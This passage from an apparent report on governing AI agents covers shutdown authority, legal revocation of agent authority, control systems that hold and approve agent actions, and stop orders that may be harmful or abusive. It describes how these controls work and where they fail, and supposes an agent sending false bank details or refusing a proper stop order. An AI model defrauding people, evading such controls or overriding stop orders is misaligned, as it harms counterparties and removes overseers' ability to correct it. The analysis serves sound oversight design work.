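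Zhao and Zhao leave decisions about deployment, secrets and changes of identity to human custodians, unless the custodians deliberately delegate them. Their migration protocol assumes the custodians are trustworthy, and it does not determine who is the custodian when two people claim the role. If the company keeps the record of epochs, it can mark the translator's copy as unauthorized, but only services that check that record will refuse the copy.

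The company could reduce the conflict by suspending the agent's permissions but still allowing export. It could attach a signed list of suspect notes to the export, so that the translator or a new provider can remove the false bank details before restarting the agent. This would not stop a dishonest user, but such a user could ignore the suspension anyway.

An employee has a much weaker claim. If the manufacturer suspended its agent and the purchasing employee then copied it to a home computer, the price limits and supplier records would still belong to the manufacturer. The employee could ask for their own personal data, but would have no right to keep buying valves in the manufacturer's name.

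### Who counts as an authorized person

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

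Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument about deployment, according to The Next Web (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). He compared an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and argued that an authorized person should therefore always be able to stop one in the middle of a task.

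This rule is sound for an agent inside one company, where the company decides who has authority. In the translator's case, both the company and the translator have a claim to be the authorized person. If the provider alone decides, its power to stop the agent also makes it harder for the customer to leave, because a customer who starts a dispute risks losing a working agent. If the user alone decides, the provider may have to keep running an agent that it believes is defrauding people.

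Both concerns are easier to meet if whoever is responsible for a particular deployment has the right to stop the agent there. The company can stop the agent on its own servers, but that does not entitle it to withhold the user's records. Once the translator restarts the agent at home, he or she becomes its operator and needs a working stop procedure. Anyone who receives false bank details can then complain to the operator of that deployment.

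Training a model to accept shutdown, as Microsoft proposes, could preserve some control after an agent moves, because the trait is in the model rather than the harness. But this only helps if the agent keeps the same model. The translator's agent now uses a different one, and nobody can tell from its exported files whether that model accepts shutdown.

### Withdrawing an agent's authority in law

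An operator that revokes an agent's token may still be legally bound by what the agent does next. Suppose the manufacturer withdraws the purchasing agent's authority at 10:20. At 10:30, the agent orders valves by email from a seller that has dealt with it for months and hasn't heard about the change.

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains the problem through the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Withdrawing permission ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself end its apparent authority, on which an outsider may rely in good faith. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had not been told. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer could have to pay for the valves.

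The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, to shorten this period of exposure. Under AULA, an organization registers its agent and links it to a legally responsible person. The parties write the limits of the agent's authority into contracts that software can check, and each party runs a program called a legal interlock that blocks any action outside those limits. Revocation can follow a breach, an instruction from the responsible person, a decision by a public authority or unregistered copying.

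When someone revokes the agent's authority, the system notifies the other parties' interlocks and invalidates every credential derived from the agent's own, so sub-agents lose their authority without separate orders. An unregistered copy has no valid credential, and a copy that presents the old credential is refused once the notice arrives. The parties can agree in advance that recording the revocation counts as legal notice.

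The system logs both when the authority ended and when the agent stopped acting. If the first is 10:20:00 and the second is 10:20:07, the contract can state who pays for an order placed in those seven seconds. Under ordinary arrangements, the parties might have to reconstruct these times from separate logs after a dispute has started.

Under AULA, the restarted agent could not use the company's authority, but the translator could register it in their own name and give it new authority. Sellers and clients would then know that the responsible person had changed.

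The main weakness is coverage, because a seller outside the system would not receive the notice. Whether an entry in the register counted as notice to that seller would depend on new legislation. An agent could also keep dealing with anyone who accepted unregistered agents. AULA is a proposed design, and the paper lists testing it in practice as an open question.

### A company changes provider and wants to keep its rules

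Suppose the manufacturer replaces the company that supplies the purchasing agent's harness. The manufacturer requires a manager to approve each order above €500, and each approval covers only that exact order. It wants the new agent to follow the same rule, and it wants the same people to be able to stop the agent.

The old provider can object that its approval software is its own product and that it cannot vouch for how a competitor interprets its records. The new provider can say it should not have to trust approvals it never saw. The manufacturer answers that neither provider granted the authority to spend the manufacturer's money.

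Majid (2026), in *HGC*, shows why copying an "approved" label is not enough. DeepSeek's harness documents an approval for a single tool call, while OpenAI's Codex can approve a whole category of commands for a session. Amazon's AgentCore can either block forbidden calls or only log them. An approval for one order could therefore become permission for many when the manufacturer switches between these products.

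Majid's proposed Host Governance Contract keeps these decisions with the customer. The agent proposes actions, and a separate control system decides which may go ahead. Majid calls this system the "host", though it need not be the computer the agent runs on. The control system keeps five linked records: which agent software it has accepted, whose authority a run uses, exactly what the agent proposed, who or what approved it, and what is known about the result.

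Each proposed action has a key

$$k = (r, a, v),$$

where $r$ identifies the run, $a$ the action and $v$ its revision. Suppose the agent proposes 20 valves at €35 for delivery to the main factory, and a manager approves. The agent then changes the delivery address. The order is now revision 2, so the approval for revision 1 no longer counts and the manager has to decide again.

After the second approval, the control system rechecks the agent's authority and permanently uses up its right to send this order. It contacts the seller only after completing both steps. If the connection fails before the seller answers, the control system records the result as unknown and doesn't resend the order.

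That night, the manufacturer switches providers. The new agent sees that the factory still needs valves and proposes ordering 20 under a new key. Majid's design holds any action that could duplicate or depend on the uncertain order, because a check for repeated keys alone would let this one through. The control system checks with the seller, finds that the first order arrived, and drops the second. A person may override the hold, but the system has to record who did so and on what authority.

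The contract treats stopping new runs, withdrawing authority, cancelling work and replacing the agent as four separate operations. For each, the control system must define what happens to actions that are waiting, approved or already sent. It must not start the new agent until it has blocked the old one from sending anything. It also must not describe a cancelled order as undone without evidence that the seller reversed it.

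Majid sets six conditions for a replacement that keeps the customer's rules intact:

- Each operation has the same meaning as before.
- The new agent gets no wider authority and no new recipients for confidential data.
- Used keys stay unusable.
- The control system can still tell who approved each action and under which policy.
- Unknown results stay unknown.
- Unfinished work and holds carry over.

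Majid also proposes 13 tests. In one, two programs try to send the same action at once. In another, the control system is crashed at three points: before it uses up the right to send, between that step and sending, and after sending. In a third, a result is lost, the agent is replaced, and the new agent proposes the same work under a different key. The last test requires an allowed action to succeed, because a system that refused everything would otherwise do well on the tests. The tester has to check what reached the seller, since an agent's own report could be wrong.

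Nobody has reported results from these tests, and the paper includes no implementation or measurements. Its safety arguments depend on every controlled action passing through the control system, and on records that nobody can alter and that survive a crash. By default, one uncertain valve order puts a hold on every controlled action in the same run, including an unrelated order for pumps. The design does not yet specify how to coordinate holds when agents delegate work across several control systems.

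This gap is common in research on agent security. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and found that work on attacks and benchmarks was fairly mature, while work on revoking an agent's abilities and governing it in operation was weak. Eleven of the papers were on attacks and ten on benchmarks, but only two were on operations.

As with Khan's gate, the manufacturer can enforce most of its demands by running the control system itself and keeping the order token there. The Data Act can help the manufacturer obtain past approval records, but it can't make the old provider hand over secret software or explain every label to a competitor, so the original contract should specify the records' format and meaning. The new provider can still stop the agent by refusing to serve its model.

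### A host wants to inspect a sealed agent

Suppose the purchasing agent runs in an enclave on the supplier's server and carries a customer's confidential drawings, which it needs to choose the right valves. The supplier's security team sees the agent contact 300 internal addresses in ten minutes and demands to inspect the agent's memory.

The supplier has a good case because the traffic looks like an attack and puts its other systems at risk. Its security team cannot tell from outside whether the cause is a harmless fault. The supplier may also have to explain the incident to its own customers.

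The manufacturer has promised to keep the drawings secret, and the customer never agreed to show them to a valve supplier. A supplier looking for commercial secrets could make the same demand and call it a security check. If the supplier cuts the agent's connection by mistake, it can restore the connection later, but once it has seen the drawings, it will still know what is in them.

The supplier can disconnect the agent but cannot force an inspection, although the manufacturer may be able to claim damages if disconnecting it breaks a hosting contract. Disconnection protects the supplier's network without exposing the drawings, so the supplier needs an inspection mainly to find the cause or decide whether to let the agent back on.

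Little in the law helps the supplier read the memory. Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 concerns the people assigned to oversee it, who would normally work for the operator. If the memory contains personal data, the manufacturer also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing it. Majid likewise treats sharing protected data with each new recipient as a separate decision, and warns that a control system cannot govern what an approved recipient later does with the data.

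The two companies could agree on a limited inspection. A small program in a second enclave would receive the agent's log and answer only questions that both sides had approved, such as whether the agent had received outside instructions to scan the network. The supplier would see the answers but not the log.

The choice of questions matters. If the supplier gets $q$ yes-or-no answers, they can distinguish at most

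$$2^q$$

possibilities. Ten answers are enough to find a price limit anywhere between €0 and €1,023, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The supplier would only have to ask whether the limit is at least €512 and keep halving the range. Both sides therefore need to review the full list of questions, and the inspection program has to refuse any others.

For a more complicated incident, the manufacturer could show the log to an independent investigator who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Either arrangement needs a reporting channel in the agent's code, so the companies have to settle it before the agent arrives. They could also agree on a list of addresses the agent may contact, which the supplier can enforce at its own network boundary without reading anything inside the enclave.

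### A stop order that would do harm

Suppose a regional health service uses an agent to schedule home visits for 400 patients. Staff discover that a faulty update is making the agent leave out eight patients a day. The operator wants to stop it immediately. The nurses object that stopping it would leave them without routes, and they would miss about 60 patients on the first day.

On those figures, an immediate stop does more harm than the fault. But if the health service keeps a printed schedule that would reduce the number of missed patients to five, stopping is better. Preparing a fallback therefore makes it easier to stop an agent when necessary.

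Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring that a high-risk system halt in a safe state. For the scheduling agent, a safe state might mean keeping the day's confirmed visits, making no further changes and giving staff a list of patients without a visit. Ending the process abruptly could lose that list. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

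The notice periods that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes suit a late payment or an expiring contract, but they could be dangerous if someone has taken over the agent. The health service could allow an immediate freeze on new decisions in every case and use notice periods only for closing the agent down.

A stop order can also be an abuse of power. Suppose the agent publishes waiting times for home visits, and a minister orders the health service to shut it down shortly before an election. The minister may say the figures are unreliable and that elected officials, not software, should run public services. Patients can answer that the figures embarrass the minister and that an official could cite "human control" to suppress any system that publishes inconvenient facts.

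Letting the agent judge whether the order is legitimate would be a poor solution, because it could refuse a proper order by mistake, and someone could persuade it that an order given in a genuine emergency was an abuse. Removing the override altogether would leave the health service unable to correct a dangerous schedule.

It is safer for the agent to obey and for people to challenge the order. The health service could let one official pause the agent but require a second, independent body to approve a permanent shutdown or the deletion of its records. AULA can similarly require two separately administered interlocks to approve actions such as large payments. The pause could expire after 72 hours unless a court or an independent board extended it. Staff could then restart the agent, but it should not restart automatically, in case the original danger remained.

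A central register would need similar safeguards. If most services accepted only registered agents, whoever ran the register could exclude an agent from much of the economy with one entry. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the people in charge should owe duties of independence to a court or regulator, but lists the governance of the register among its open questions. If a minister ordered a shutdown before an election, a log of the order would help in court, but perhaps only after the vote.

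Being able to take data elsewhere gives users some protection when review is slow. A patients' group with a lawful copy of the published figures could put them online through another host, without access to medical records or the authority to schedule visits. The minister could still stop the health service's agent, but would need a separate legal basis to make the new host remove the figures.
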